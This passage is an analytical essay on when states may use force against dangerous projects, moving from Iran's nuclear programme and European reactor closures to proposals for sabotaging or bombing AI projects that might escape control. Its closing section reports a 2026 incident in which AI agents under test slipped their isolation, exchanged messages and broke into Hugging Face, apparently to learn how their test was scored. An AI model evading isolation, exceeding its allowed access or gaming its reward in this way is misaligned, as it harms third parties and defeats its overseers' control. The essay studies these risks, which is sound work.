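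The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, partly to stop it from getting a bomb. After two months of war, the United States still estimated that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a weapon once it decided to. That time is counted from the decision, so the estimate doesn't shrink as time passes. On this estimate, the bombing in 2025 added roughly half a year of warning, and the second war had added no more by May 2026. One reason is that American forces mostly attacked conventional military targets in the second war. Another may be that few nuclear targets remained within easy reach.

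The estimate could understate what the attackers achieved. The American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, argues that losing its air defences has made it harder for Iran to protect a rush for a bomb. David Albright, a former UN inspector, thinks Israel's killing of leading scientists has made it uncertain whether an Iranian bomb would work. He told Reuters that attackers can destroy practical know-how, even though they can't bomb knowledge out of existence.

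However, the outside world now knows far less about Iran's nuclear programme. Before June 2025, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, visited Iranian facilities almost every day (The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). Iran has not let them into the bombed sites since. In November 2026 they could not say where its 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium were. The agency estimates that this would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

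The timing of the first attack was particularly unlucky. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the agency that it had another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that seventeen months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

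Nobody has shown that Iran has decided to build a bomb, and it has long denied wanting one. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) raises the possibility that the war has strengthened the argument within Iran for building one. Without inspectors, other governments will find it hard to tell whether Iran has decided to do so.

### Hiding, scattering and hurrying

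A government that has lost a laboratory to bombing will probably build the next one somewhere safer from attack. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear programme, says Iran built its underground sites because Israel and the United States were threatening to attack (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes on nuclear sites*, 2026). That explanation is convenient for him, but Braut-Hegghammer had warned in 2011 that attacks could drive programmes underground and leave outsiders with a false sense of security.

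American officials believe Iran plans to shelter its nuclear programme in a fortified site under Pickaxe Mountain, according to *Iran plans to use Pickaxe Mountain as shelter for nuclear program* (Israel National News, 2026). In late November 2026 President Trump said he would certainly hit the site if the strikes resumed, but that "we haven't seen any real activity there" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *US could hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume*). The lack of visible activity could mean that Iran is waiting or that it is working out of sight.

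Secrecy is even worse for a government that fears an accident. It slows down a bomb programme, which is dangerous if it succeeds, by making it harder to buy parts and consult foreign experts. But a virus laboratory can cause a disaster when something goes wrong, and a hidden one has no foreign inspectors and fewer people to notice mistakes. Its staff also cannot call for outside help without revealing the laboratory.

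Losing the know-how that Albright mentions may also make an accident more likely. Killing the most experienced scientists in a bomb programme may prevent a working bomb, but if attackers kill the most experienced people in a virus laboratory, their replacements may not know that the filters fail in damp weather.

Scattering the work increases the number of places where something can go wrong. Fortune reported an early assessment that Iran had moved at least some of its uranium out of several sites before the American strikes. Uranium in a sealed container can sit in a tunnel for years, but live virus spread across five improvised buildings would need filters and a trained team in each one. A government that expects another raid may also hurry to finish its vaccine.

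Delay is also worth less when the danger is an accident. Half a year of extra warning is useful against a country that might build a bomb, because diplomats can negotiate or its government may change. If a raid closes the virus laboratory for a year and the same people then reopen it with the same filters, the raid has only postponed the leak. The delay reduces the danger only if somebody uses the time to make the work safer, and the raid makes the cooperation this requires much harder.

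A good-faith actor might react less defiantly than Iraq did. The director wants a vaccine, not a weapon, and her government may decide that the research is no longer worth pursuing. Braut-Hegghammer's pattern suggests that the government is more likely to give up if the project is new and the country has few other experts. But an attack by a neighbour it had no quarrel with might also make the government want weapons, even if it had never wanted them before.

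### When the attack causes the accident

Bombs can also release what the attacker wanted to keep contained. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council in June 2025 that the most dangerous place to attack in Iran would be the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which holds thousands of kilograms of nuclear material. He said a direct hit could release a very large amount of radioactivity, and a hit that only cut the plant's two power lines could do the same, because the reactor's core might then melt. Other governments in the region had telephoned him to say they were worried.

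The attackers did not hit the reactor, but in the 2026 war a strike on 18 March destroyed a structure about 350 metres from it, and reports of another attack at the site followed in early April. Neither raised radiation levels. Global Issues' *UN nuclear agency chief 'deeply concerned' by reports of latest attack on Iran power plant* (2026) reports Grossi's warning that even the outlying buildings of a nuclear plant may hold vital safety equipment. He has also warned of a very large radioactive release if anyone hit the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates (World Nuclear News, *Grossi warns at Security Council against attacks on nuclear plants*).

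Radiation outside the bombed enrichment plants stayed normal, so an attack on a nuclear site does not always cause a disaster. Enrichment plants hold uranium that has never been in a reactor, which is far less radioactive than the contents of a working core. Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor before it started running. An attack is therefore least likely to cause a release if it comes early, before nuclear fuel or a virus is on site. But the evidence of danger is also weakest then, and the builder has the most time to change its plans.

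Bombing makes even less sense against a reactor that is already overheating. Its core needs cooling, and explosions are likely to wreck the pumps and the building that holds the radioactivity in. If outsiders had to use force, they would need to seize the plant and send in engineers who knew how to run it. Those engineers would probably need help from the plant's staff, whom the outsiders would have just overpowered.

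All this changes the model, where we assumed that an attack always worked. Suppose the rival still thinks the risk is 20 per cent, but the attack has only an even chance of ending the project for good. If it fails, the builder starts again in secret and in a hurry, and the risk rises to 30 per cent. The attack then reduces the rival's expected loss from 20 to 15. If the attack also has a 3 per cent chance of causing the accident, the expected loss rises to about 18. The rival has given up 12 to reduce its expected loss by about 2. We have not counted the chance of a wider war, which determined the result of the earlier calculation of expected deaths.

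### How Europe closed its most dangerous reactors

Western governments faced a danger of this kind after the Soviet Union collapsed. Several countries were running old Soviet-designed reactors that Western experts considered unsafe and not worth upgrading. The reactors' owners meant no harm and needed the electricity. Western governments downwind offered money, and in several cases membership of the European Union (EU), in return for closing the reactors.

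| Plant | Reactors closed | Main inducement |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, Ukraine | Unit 2 in 1991 after a fire, unit 1 in 1996, unit 3 in December 2000 | A 1995 agreement with the G7 countries and the European Commission on grants and loans |
| Kozloduy 1–4, Bulgaria | Two at the end of 2002, two at the end of 2006 | Joining the EU in 2007, with aid |
| Bohunice V1, Slovakia | One at the end of 2006, one at the end of 2008 | Joining the EU in 2004, with aid |
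| Ignalina, Lithuania | One at the end of 2004, one at the end of 2009 | Joining the EU in 2004, with aid |

Ukraine's government did not share the Western view of the risk. Its parliament had voted to close Chernobyl after the disaster, but changed its mind in 1993 because the country was short of electricity. Under the 1995 agreement, Ukraine was to close the plant by 2000 and receive more than $2 billion of Western support, mostly as loans. Part of the money was to finish two newer reactors as replacements. The last reactor at Chernobyl closed on time, although the parties argued for years about the replacements, which Ukraine completed in 2004 largely at its own expense.

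Bulgaria shows what can happen when nobody enforces a promise. In 1993 it accepted a Western safety grant and agreed to close the four oldest reactors at its Kozloduy nuclear plant by the end of 1998, if it had other sources of electricity. It was still running all four when the deadline passed. The EU then made closure a condition of membership, and Bulgaria shut the last two only hours before it joined.

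EU membership also helped secure promises that fell due after a country joined. Lithuania and Slovakia each still had two reactors to close when they joined, and the EU could no longer press them by withholding membership. But their accession treaty set the closing dates, and the EU had a court that could enforce them. In Fearon's account, rival states usually lack this kind of enforcement.

Lithuania and Slovakia both came under pressure to break their promises to close reactors. The Ignalina plant had supplied most of Lithuania's electricity. In a 2008 referendum, almost nine out of ten voters wanted to keep the plant's second reactor running, but turnout was too low for the result to count. In January 2009, when a dispute between Russia and Ukraine cut off Slovakia's gas, the Slovak government announced that it would restart the Bohunice reactor it had closed days earlier. The gas supply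 resumed, and the government never restarted the reactor.

EU support for closing and dismantling the reactors in Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia came to about €3.8 billion between 1999 and 2020. The European Court of Auditors estimated in 2016 that the work would cost at least €5.7 billion in total, and twice as much with the final disposal of the most radioactive waste.

Negotiating the closure of Chernobyl was also slow. The last reactor there ran for more than fourteen years after the one beside it exploded. If the chance of another disaster was 1 per cent a year, the total chance over that time was about 13 per cent. Nobody knows the true figure, and engineers had made the reactors safer after 1986. But the people living downwind were partly relying on luck, and a defender of force can fairly count those years of danger against negotiation.

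Not every government accepted. The EU offered Armenia about €100 million towards closing its Metsamor plant, which stands in an earthquake zone, but Armenia kept it running because it had few other sources of power. Russia still operates reactors of the Chernobyl type, after modifying them. The offers succeeded in countries that wanted something only the EU could give and that were not its enemies. An isolated government with a dangerous laboratory might not want anything its neighbour could offer.

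Comparing these closures with the bombing of nuclear sites is somewhat biased against force, because governments tend to bomb where they think bargaining is hopeless, so force is used in harder cases. The closures do show that a bargain is possible with a good-faith actor even when the two sides disagree about the risk, the project is valuable and the promises take a decade to carry out.

### When has a state tried everything else?

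A government that wants to attack will say it tried diplomacy first, so applying the last-resort condition means judging whether it tried hard enough.

Under the model, one test of whether force is a last resort is how much the rival offered to pay first. If it was prepared to attack at a loss of 12 to itself, it should have been prepared to pay 12 for a closure it could verify. It should have offered more, because the 12 leaves out the scientists, cleaners and neighbours whom the attack would kill. A government that sends only a warning and a small payment before spending billions on a war has chosen the option that harms mostly foreigners before exhausting the alternatives.

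The laboratory's neighbour would also have to offer something that meets the director's objection to closing. Lithuania objected to closing Ignalina chiefly over electricity, and the director would object over the vaccine. A cash payment to her government might not persuade her or the government, but a safer building elsewhere or a share in a joint research programme might. The offer needs inspections and staged payments, so that she can't take the money and keep the laboratory running, and the neighbour can't stop paying once it is empty.

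Paying people to stop doing dangerous things may encourage others to start. A government that saw Ukraine receive Western money might keep an old reactor running in the hope of an offer. Offering replacement power or better equipment instead of cash makes this less attractive. Braut-Hegghammer points to North Korea's agreement with the United States, which she dates from 1994 to 2000, as a sign that engagement works better than isolation. But North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, so a bargain that holds for years can still fail.

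The principle of last resort requires a state to try only alternatives that have some chance of working before the accident happens, so it does not have to keep making offers forever. For an old reactor with a small yearly risk, slow negotiation is usually good enough, and better equipment can reduce the risk in the meantime, as it did at several of the European plants while talks continued. If the builder has refused inspectors, equipment and a generous payment, and the risk is high and rising, the neighbour can reasonably claim to have run out of gentler options.

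The neighbour would still have to compare attacking with only protecting its own people. A raid that scatters the work among hidden buildings may leave it in more danger than before. If so, having no better option is not a reason to attack, and the money would be better spent on vaccines, hospital beds and an early-warning system along the border.

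## Should states be ready to attack AI projects that may escape control?

Unlike a virus laboratory, an advanced AI project might make its owner a great power, so a government may want to stop one for two different reasons. It may fear that a rival will build a superintelligence, an AI system far better than people at nearly all mental work, and use it to dominate everyone else. Or it may fear that the rival will lose control of the system by accident, which could happen even if the rival is acting in good faith.

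The two fears call for different kinds of reassurance. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) address only the first. They ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. The United States might make public promises that would be embarrassing to break, or take steps that would make it very difficult to dominate other countries. The two main obstacles they see are that the gains from breaking a promise could outweigh any ordinary penalty, and that a government that is restrained today may change its mind or lose office.

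A country that fears an accident would want evidence that the system was safe, and even a believable promise of restraint would not reassure it. But evidence of safety could make a country that fears domination more anxious, because a system its owner can control is more useful as a weapon.

The second fear also leaves more room for states to help each other. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that no state gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. They compare this with the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A government sincerely worried about an accident should therefore be willing to share what it knows about AI safety. If it keeps its best methods secret while threatening to bomb a rival for being careless,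 others may reasonably suspect that it is really afraid of falling behind.

### A moratorium enforced by airstrikes

In a 2023 essay for Time magazine, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for all large AI training to stop. He wanted a worldwide limit on the computing power anyone could use to train a system, with no exception for governments or armies. The limit would fall as training methods became more efficient. States would also track every specialised chip sold.

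Yudkowsky thought that if a country outside the agreement built a large computing cluster, other states should fear war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted allied nuclear powers to say openly that they would run some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

His argument is entirely about losing control. He asked governments not to treat the matter as a conflict between national interests, because everyone would live or die together. The argument also depends on his belief that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Most people who worry about AI think the danger is much smaller, so they give more weight to the risk of nuclear war.

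Suppose a nuclear-armed country has not signed the agreement, and a coalition gives it six months to dismantle its data centres. The country may think the coalition is bluffing, or that giving in would lead to more demands. It could use the six months to hide its computers, or to speed up its research in the hope that AI will help defend it. If it has not complied by the deadline, the coalition must back down or attack a nuclear power.

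Defenders of the proposal reply that this is not ordinary blackmail, because coalition members would obey the same limit themselves, start with diplomacy and sanctions, and demand only that the country stop. This is a good reply to the charge of hypocrisy, but it does not make the threat more believable. An airstrike on a nuclear power would be much more dangerous than one on a weak country, and the countries most able to build a superintelligence are nuclear powers.

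A different difficulty arises with a weak country that never agreed to the limit, which might build a cluster to look for a cure for a disease that kills thousands of its citizens every year. Its scientists would be in much the same position as the director of the virus laboratory. If the coalition wanted them to stop, it would first have to offer them another way to find the cure, such as time on computers it already monitored.

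### A treaty with a right to attack

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed version of such an agreement, written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. In the draft, the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The researchers mainly fear losing control of AI, though they think a halt would also make conflict between states less likely. They accept that the United States would give up its technological lead.

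The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 calculations in total, and would require approval and monitoring for runs that use between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more than 16 leading AI chips, or the equivalent, would have to move them to a monitored site. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The coalition would also ban research that could make AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

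Article XII of the draft allows what it calls "Protective Actions". Its main terms are these:

- A member may act if it has credible evidence that any state or other actor, inside or outside the agreement, is breaking the main restrictions in order to develop superintelligence, or is about to.
- It may use cyber operations or military force against AI hardware and the facilities that directly support the work.
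- Force is a last resort. Except in an emergency, the member must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.
- It must publicly explain what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop. It may not seize territory or use the attack to change a government.
- Other members may not retaliate against an attack that meets these conditions.
- The agreement's Executive Council reviews the attack afterwards. If it finds that the attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can call for sanctions.

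The institute argues that these terms would make war less likely. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), states that understood the danger might attack dangerous projects anyway, so the agreement gives them alternatives. A member accused of cheating has five days to explain itself. If the Council then orders an inspection, the member must let inspectors in within 24 hours. David Abecassis, who helped write the draft, thinks of the members as a defensive military coalition, like former enemies united against a common threat.

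This is better for members than a surprise raid because they would have two advantages that the virus laboratory's director lacked. They would have agreed to the limits in advance, and an innocent government would have a quick way to clear its name.

Countries outside the agreement would not have consented to its terms. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, written to accompany Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, justifies attacking them by appealing to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and says that self-defence may require "pre-emptive actions". But such an attack would be preventive, and would face the same legal objections as bombing the virus laboratory. The draft also compares the danger from a non-member that creates a superintelligence to a mass thermonuclear exchange. The comparison has the same weakness as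 Bostrom's comparison with missiles fired at random.

The draft also lets a single member decide to attack, so the most alarmed government may decide for all of them. The Council judges the attack only afterwards. It would at first consist of the United States and China and decide by consensus, so either country could block a ruling against itself unless the attacker's vote were set aside. The version on the book's website, If Anyone Builds It's *Article XII*, also requires the Council to report to all the members, which would at least make a biased review harder to hide. Requiring a second government to agree before anyone attacked would be a stronger safeguard, as the example of the nine states showed.

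The limit is also low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese system that the public was already using in 2025, took about four times as many calculations to train as the draft would allow. A country could therefore break the rule by building something no more dangerous than existing products. Scher and colleagues defend the low limit by arguing that nobody knows how much training makes a system dangerous, and that better methods will make future systems of the same size more capable. Those are good reasons to inspect or sanction a country that exceeds the limit, but much weaker reasons to kill people there. Proportionality depends on how dangerous the particular project is, and breaking a cautious rule is weak evidence of that danger.

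Attacks must be proportionate under the draft, but it requires attackers to limit harm to civilians only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". An attacker could read this as permission to put the mission before civilians' safety whenever the two conflicted.

A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice, during which the others could act to make sure it had no means of building a superintelligence. They might manage this with a small country, but it is hard to see how China could do it to the United States, or the United States to China. The draft itself says that governments do not yet have the political will to accept such an agreement.

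### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) assumes less cooperation between states. It argues that if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world with AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. Each state knows this, so each has a reason not to try. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

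The argument for sabotage combines two fears. A state that builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it would threaten its rivals' survival, and a state that loses control of one would threaten everyone. Rivals therefore have a motive for sabotage even if they disagree about which outcome is more likely. This makes the threat of sabotage more credible, but it also means that a developer who wants only to cure diseases faces the same threat as one who wants to rule the world.

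MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. A state that launches nuclear missiles can expect its enemy to strike back afterwards. Under MAIM, sabotage has to come before the project succeeds, because afterwards it may be too late. For the threat to work, several things must therefore be true:

- Rivals can tell in time that a project has become dangerous.
- They can disable it, or at least delay it for long enough to matter.
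- The builder believes that they will do so, and that they will leave it alone if it stops.
- Both sides know which projects are acceptable, and can keep sabotage from turning into a war.

Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that this would take effort from states. They want governments to explain in advance how they would respond to a dangerous project, build data centres far from cities, and be more open about what they are doing.

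Several writers doubt that this would be enough. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably won't work. Abecassis proposed changes that he thought MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. In a critical commentary, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr asked whether the scheme was viable and whether it would lead to escalation.

The first condition is a problem because satellites, which can count missiles, can't show what a computer program is able to do. Rendall and colleagues note that even tests of AI systems are often imprecise or misleading. A government could therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Sabotage may also fail, because the builder may have copies of its programs elsewhere and will still have its researchers. If the sabotage is secret, a state may enter a crisis without realising that an enemy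 has damaged its systems, and both sides could then expect to win a war.

A supporter of MAIM can answer that a threat does not have to be certain to deter. A government may hesitate to spend billions on a project if a rival has even a 50% chance of wrecking it. This answer is reasonable if the government wants to dominate the world and has other ways to achieve its aims, but less convincing if it is already desperate. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that officials in a race might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind. Officials willing to risk their own country's survival might also bet that they can keep the project hidden.

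Hiding or rushing an AI project would make an accident more likely, just as it would at the virus laboratory. Rendall and colleagues think a race by itself would leave less time for safety research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it. Threats of sabotage could make both problems worse unless the two governments also agreed on inspections.

The alternatives to MAIM mostly address the fear of domination. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that states cannot trust their rivals not to use a superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that this overlooks the possibility that states could deliberately build such trust. They admit that this would be very hard if a rival were certain that the United States wanted to dominate it and would soon be able to. But a rival that is unsure of either point may need only a little reassurance to decide against a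 war.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, proposes that the United States prepare to withstand a rival developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI here means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. A country that could cope with coming second would have less reason to start a war to prevent that.

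Resilience is hard to combine with MAIM, which works only if AI projects stay vulnerable to sabotage. The more resilient a country makes its own AI industry, the less its rivals can count on stopping it. Resilience would help with small accidents, such as an AI system that escapes and disrupts electricity supplies, but it would help much less against a system capable of taking control from everyone.

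### When both sides fear the same accident

If both governments believe in the danger of an accident, they may not need to threaten each other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), another RAND study, models the competition between the United States and China as a game. In the simplest version, their economies would grow most if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. The prospect of "wonder weapons", repeated rounds of play and the possibility of a first strike make the conflict worse. But when Root adds risks that the two countries share, such as an AI system with the wrong goals, cooperation becomes possible.

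An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose two states can each race or hold back. Each gains 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 5 and the other gains nothing. Each state therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does.

Now suppose that every project in the race also risks an accident, with an expected loss of 3 to each state. A state that races alone gains 5 but expects to lose 3, which leaves it with 2, less than the 3 it would get if both held back. If its rival races, it gets −5 by joining in and −3 by holding back. Both states now prefer to hold back whatever the other does, so neither has a dangerous project for the other to attack.

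The result depends on what the leaders believe about the risk. If they put the expected loss at 0.5 instead of 3, each government again does better by racing. If only one government believes in the danger, it holds back while the other goes ahead, and it may start to consider force. Persuading the other government that the risk is real would then do more good than threatening it, because a government that believed in the risk would have its own reason to stop.

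### Would nuclear-armed rivals really attack?

Writers who study the fear of domination disagree widely about how likely a preventive war is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of the range, and a 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash at the low end. Burdette and Demelash think that such a war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that the odds depend heavily on what leaders believe AI will do.

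Rendall and colleagues also see reasons for doubt. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and leaders may dismiss the idea as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a project. Bombing its data centres might work better, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war with the other over research that looks harmless.

Rendall and colleagues do not rule out such an attack, however. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles placed near its coast. A government might take a similar risk if it thought a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. This would be most likely if the rival's best AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. Rendall and colleagues also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race would make a crisis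 there more dangerous, even if neither side had planned to attack a data centre.

These exceptions mostly concern domination, and a leader who feared only an accident would reason somewhat differently. Nuclear weapons deter an attack because the attacker has a great deal to lose, but a leader who was certain that a project was about to kill everyone would have little to lose from retaliation. Few leaders are likely to be that certain. Leaders who think the danger is small or imaginary are unlikely to start a war over it, but they are also unlikely to make their own projects safer.

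Leaders could also be wrong about what their rivals are doing. Rendall and colleagues find little sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that claims of such a race come almost entirely from people and organisations linked to the United States. Many of them are in the technology industry, which may benefit if the government believes these claims. The invasion of Iraq, justified by weapons stockpiles that were never found, shows how much harm can come from acting on a threat that many people have an interest in believing.

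The proposals and studies treat the two fears as follows:

| Source | Fear that a rival will dominate | Fear that a rival will lose control | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's 2023 essay | Rejected as the wrong way to see the problem | Central | Worldwide moratorium, with airstrikes if necessary |
| Scher and colleagues | Secondary | Central | Treaty with inspections, and force as a last resort |
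| Hendrycks and colleagues | Central | Also a reason for sabotage | Deterrence by threatening sabotage |
| Patell and Guest | Central | Not considered | Believable promises of restraint |
| Root | Central in the simpler games | Added in the final game | Cooperation becomes possible once the risk is shared |
| Rendall and colleagues | One of three dangers, along with war | Potentially the worst danger | Avoid a race and share safety research |

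### How far do experts disagree about the danger?

Settling the moral question requires some idea of how likely the accident is, and estimates vary widely. Scher and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey, 38 per cent of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent scientists in the field, has put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent, while Yudkowsky thinks it is close to certain.

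Some experts doubt that numerical estimates of this risk mean much. Fearon, whose account of bargaining appeared earlier, has asked how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence if nobody can yet conceive of one. Rendall and colleagues reply that a danger can be hard to imagine and still be likely, and that people once found viruses hard to imagine. This is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses the danger, but it does not show how likely the danger is. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023, found it hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none.

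Only an estimate like Yudkowsky's would meet Dipert's demand that a threat be "all but certain". The formula for expected deaths shows how much depends on which estimate is right. Suppose, as before, that an attack has an even chance of stopping a project that could kill all 8 billion people, and that a wider war would kill a billion. Leaving out the deaths in the attack itself, the results are:

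| Chance that the project kills everyone | If it is stopped, chance that another project does so instead | Expected deaths the attack prevents | The attack saves lives only if the chance of war is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 16 million | 1.6% |
| 10% | 60% | 160 million | 16% |
| 10% | 95% | 20 million | 2% |
| 95% | 60% | 1.5 billion | No limit, since it would save lives even if war were certain |
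| 95% | 95% | 190 million | 19% |

People who disagree about how dangerous a project is are bound to disagree about whether to attack it, even if they share the same values. But the chance of catastrophe after an attack matters almost as much as the chance without one. Someone who is 95 per cent sure that a project will kill everyone should still hesitate to attack it if another project is almost certain to do the same.

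### Would stopping one project stop the danger?

If one project were destroyed, another would probably soon reach the same point. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped all its work, a company in China might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, someone elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. By the same reasoning, an attack that destroyed every American project would give the world about six more months. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 projects in 37 countries working towards artificial general intelligence, several of them run by people who dismissed concerns about safety.

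Training a dangerous AI system also gets easier over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to train a system of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a project would need only 1/243 as many after five years. A few years after an attack wrecked a data centre the size of a factory, an equally dangerous project might then fit in an ordinary office building.

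This is a strong objection to attacking a single project, but Yudkowsky and the MIRI researchers want almost every country to agree to stop first, so that force would be needed only against the few that refused. If the agreement worked, destroying one project could make a real difference, because there might be no other ready to replace it.

Most of the safety would then come from the agreement rather than from military force. The coalition would control the supply of chips and could cut off trade, so it could often make a small country that defied it stop without attacking. If the United States or China refused, sanctions would be weaker and an attack much more dangerous. Force would be useful mainly against a country strong enough to resist sanctions but too weak to start a disastrous war, or in an emergency when sanctions would take too long.

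A short delay could still be worthwhile if people used it well. If researchers were six months away from learning how to control a superintelligence, an attack that delayed the project by six months might save everyone. But nobody knows how long that research will take, which is why Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades.

### Are developers who admit the risk still faultless?

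Unlike the virus laboratory's director, who honestly believed her work was safe, some leaders of AI companies have said publicly that AI might cause a catastrophe. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 per cent, according to Scher and colleagues. Sam Altman wrote in 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI, that superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2017 Elon Musk, who later founded xAI, called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation.

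These statements are about AI in general. Amodei did not say that Anthropic's next system had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and he might think most of the danger comes from other developers. A laboratory director who said that her own virus had a 10 per cent chance of ending civilisation, and carried on, would look more clearly reckless.

Recklessness also requires an unjustifiable risk, and AI developers can offer a justification. Musk has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen anyway. Others have argued that it is better for careful developers to lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar case for the United States in 2024, writing that a healthy lead would let it spend extra time on safety at the critical moment.

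This argument could excuse a developer only if the developer were more careful than its rivals and would use its lead to slow down when necessary. The developer should also support rules that would make everyone slow down together, since its excuse is that it cannot safely stop alone. If a company said it was racing only because others were, and then lobbied against limits on the whole industry, its excuse would be much weaker. Rendall and colleagues add that trying to stay ahead can speed up the race, which increases the risk the leader wanted to reduce.

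Whether a developer is liable to attack should depend on whether it knows, or ought to know, about a serious danger, not on whether it admits this. If speaking honestly made developers liable, others would learn to keep quiet. After years of public warnings from leading scientists, a developer that has never looked into the danger is at least negligent. So although these companies may mean no harm, few of their leaders could claim to be faultless if their systems caused a catastrophe.

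The senior researchers have much the same knowledge. They can usually find other well-paid work, unlike the technician in the poor town. That makes them more responsible for the danger than most of the virus laboratory's staff.

The developers would seldom be in the data centre when an attacker bombed it. Data centres need electricians, guards and maintenance workers, who take no part in designing the systems and may not know what the computers are doing. The same computers may handle hospital records or payments for people who have never heard of the project. An attacker who justified the bombing by the developers' recklessness would mostly kill people who were not reckless, and would have to justify their deaths as the lesser evil. Even a saboteur who only disabled the hardware would have to weigh the harm to patients whose hospital lost its records.

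### What happened in 2026

Until recently, almost all claims about losing control of AI were speculation. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored.

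OpenAI did not intend to harm Hugging Face, so the attack was an accident by a good-faith, though perhaps careless, actor. Rendall and colleagues cite the reports on it as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to obtain the rewards they have learned to pursue. The attack is a warning, so if something similar happens again, OpenAI and other developers will find it hard to claim that nobody could have foreseen it. However, the attack does not show that such a system could overpower humanity, since people found and contained the agents.

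It is also worrying that Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. If the agents had broken into a power company in a foreign country instead, that country's government would have spent those four days looking for a culprit, and it might well have blamed a hostile state. OpenAI could not have corrected the mistake, because it did not yet know what its agents had done.

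Governments have responded cautiously. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration still opposes regulation, arguing that the United States could fall behind its competitors. But in September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a dialogue about superintelligence, Axios reported. MIRI had suggested secure lines between senior AI and cybersecurity officials, and advance notice of large training runs, as early steps towards its own proposed agreement.

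Such a channel is most useful when nobody intended any harm. A government that finds an escaped AI system in a rival's network could say so at once, explain how to stop it and offer help. The rival would have to decide whether to believe this, since a government caught in a deliberate attack could also claim it was an accident. The rival would have more reason to believe it if the first government handed over the system's records and let foreign experts examine them.
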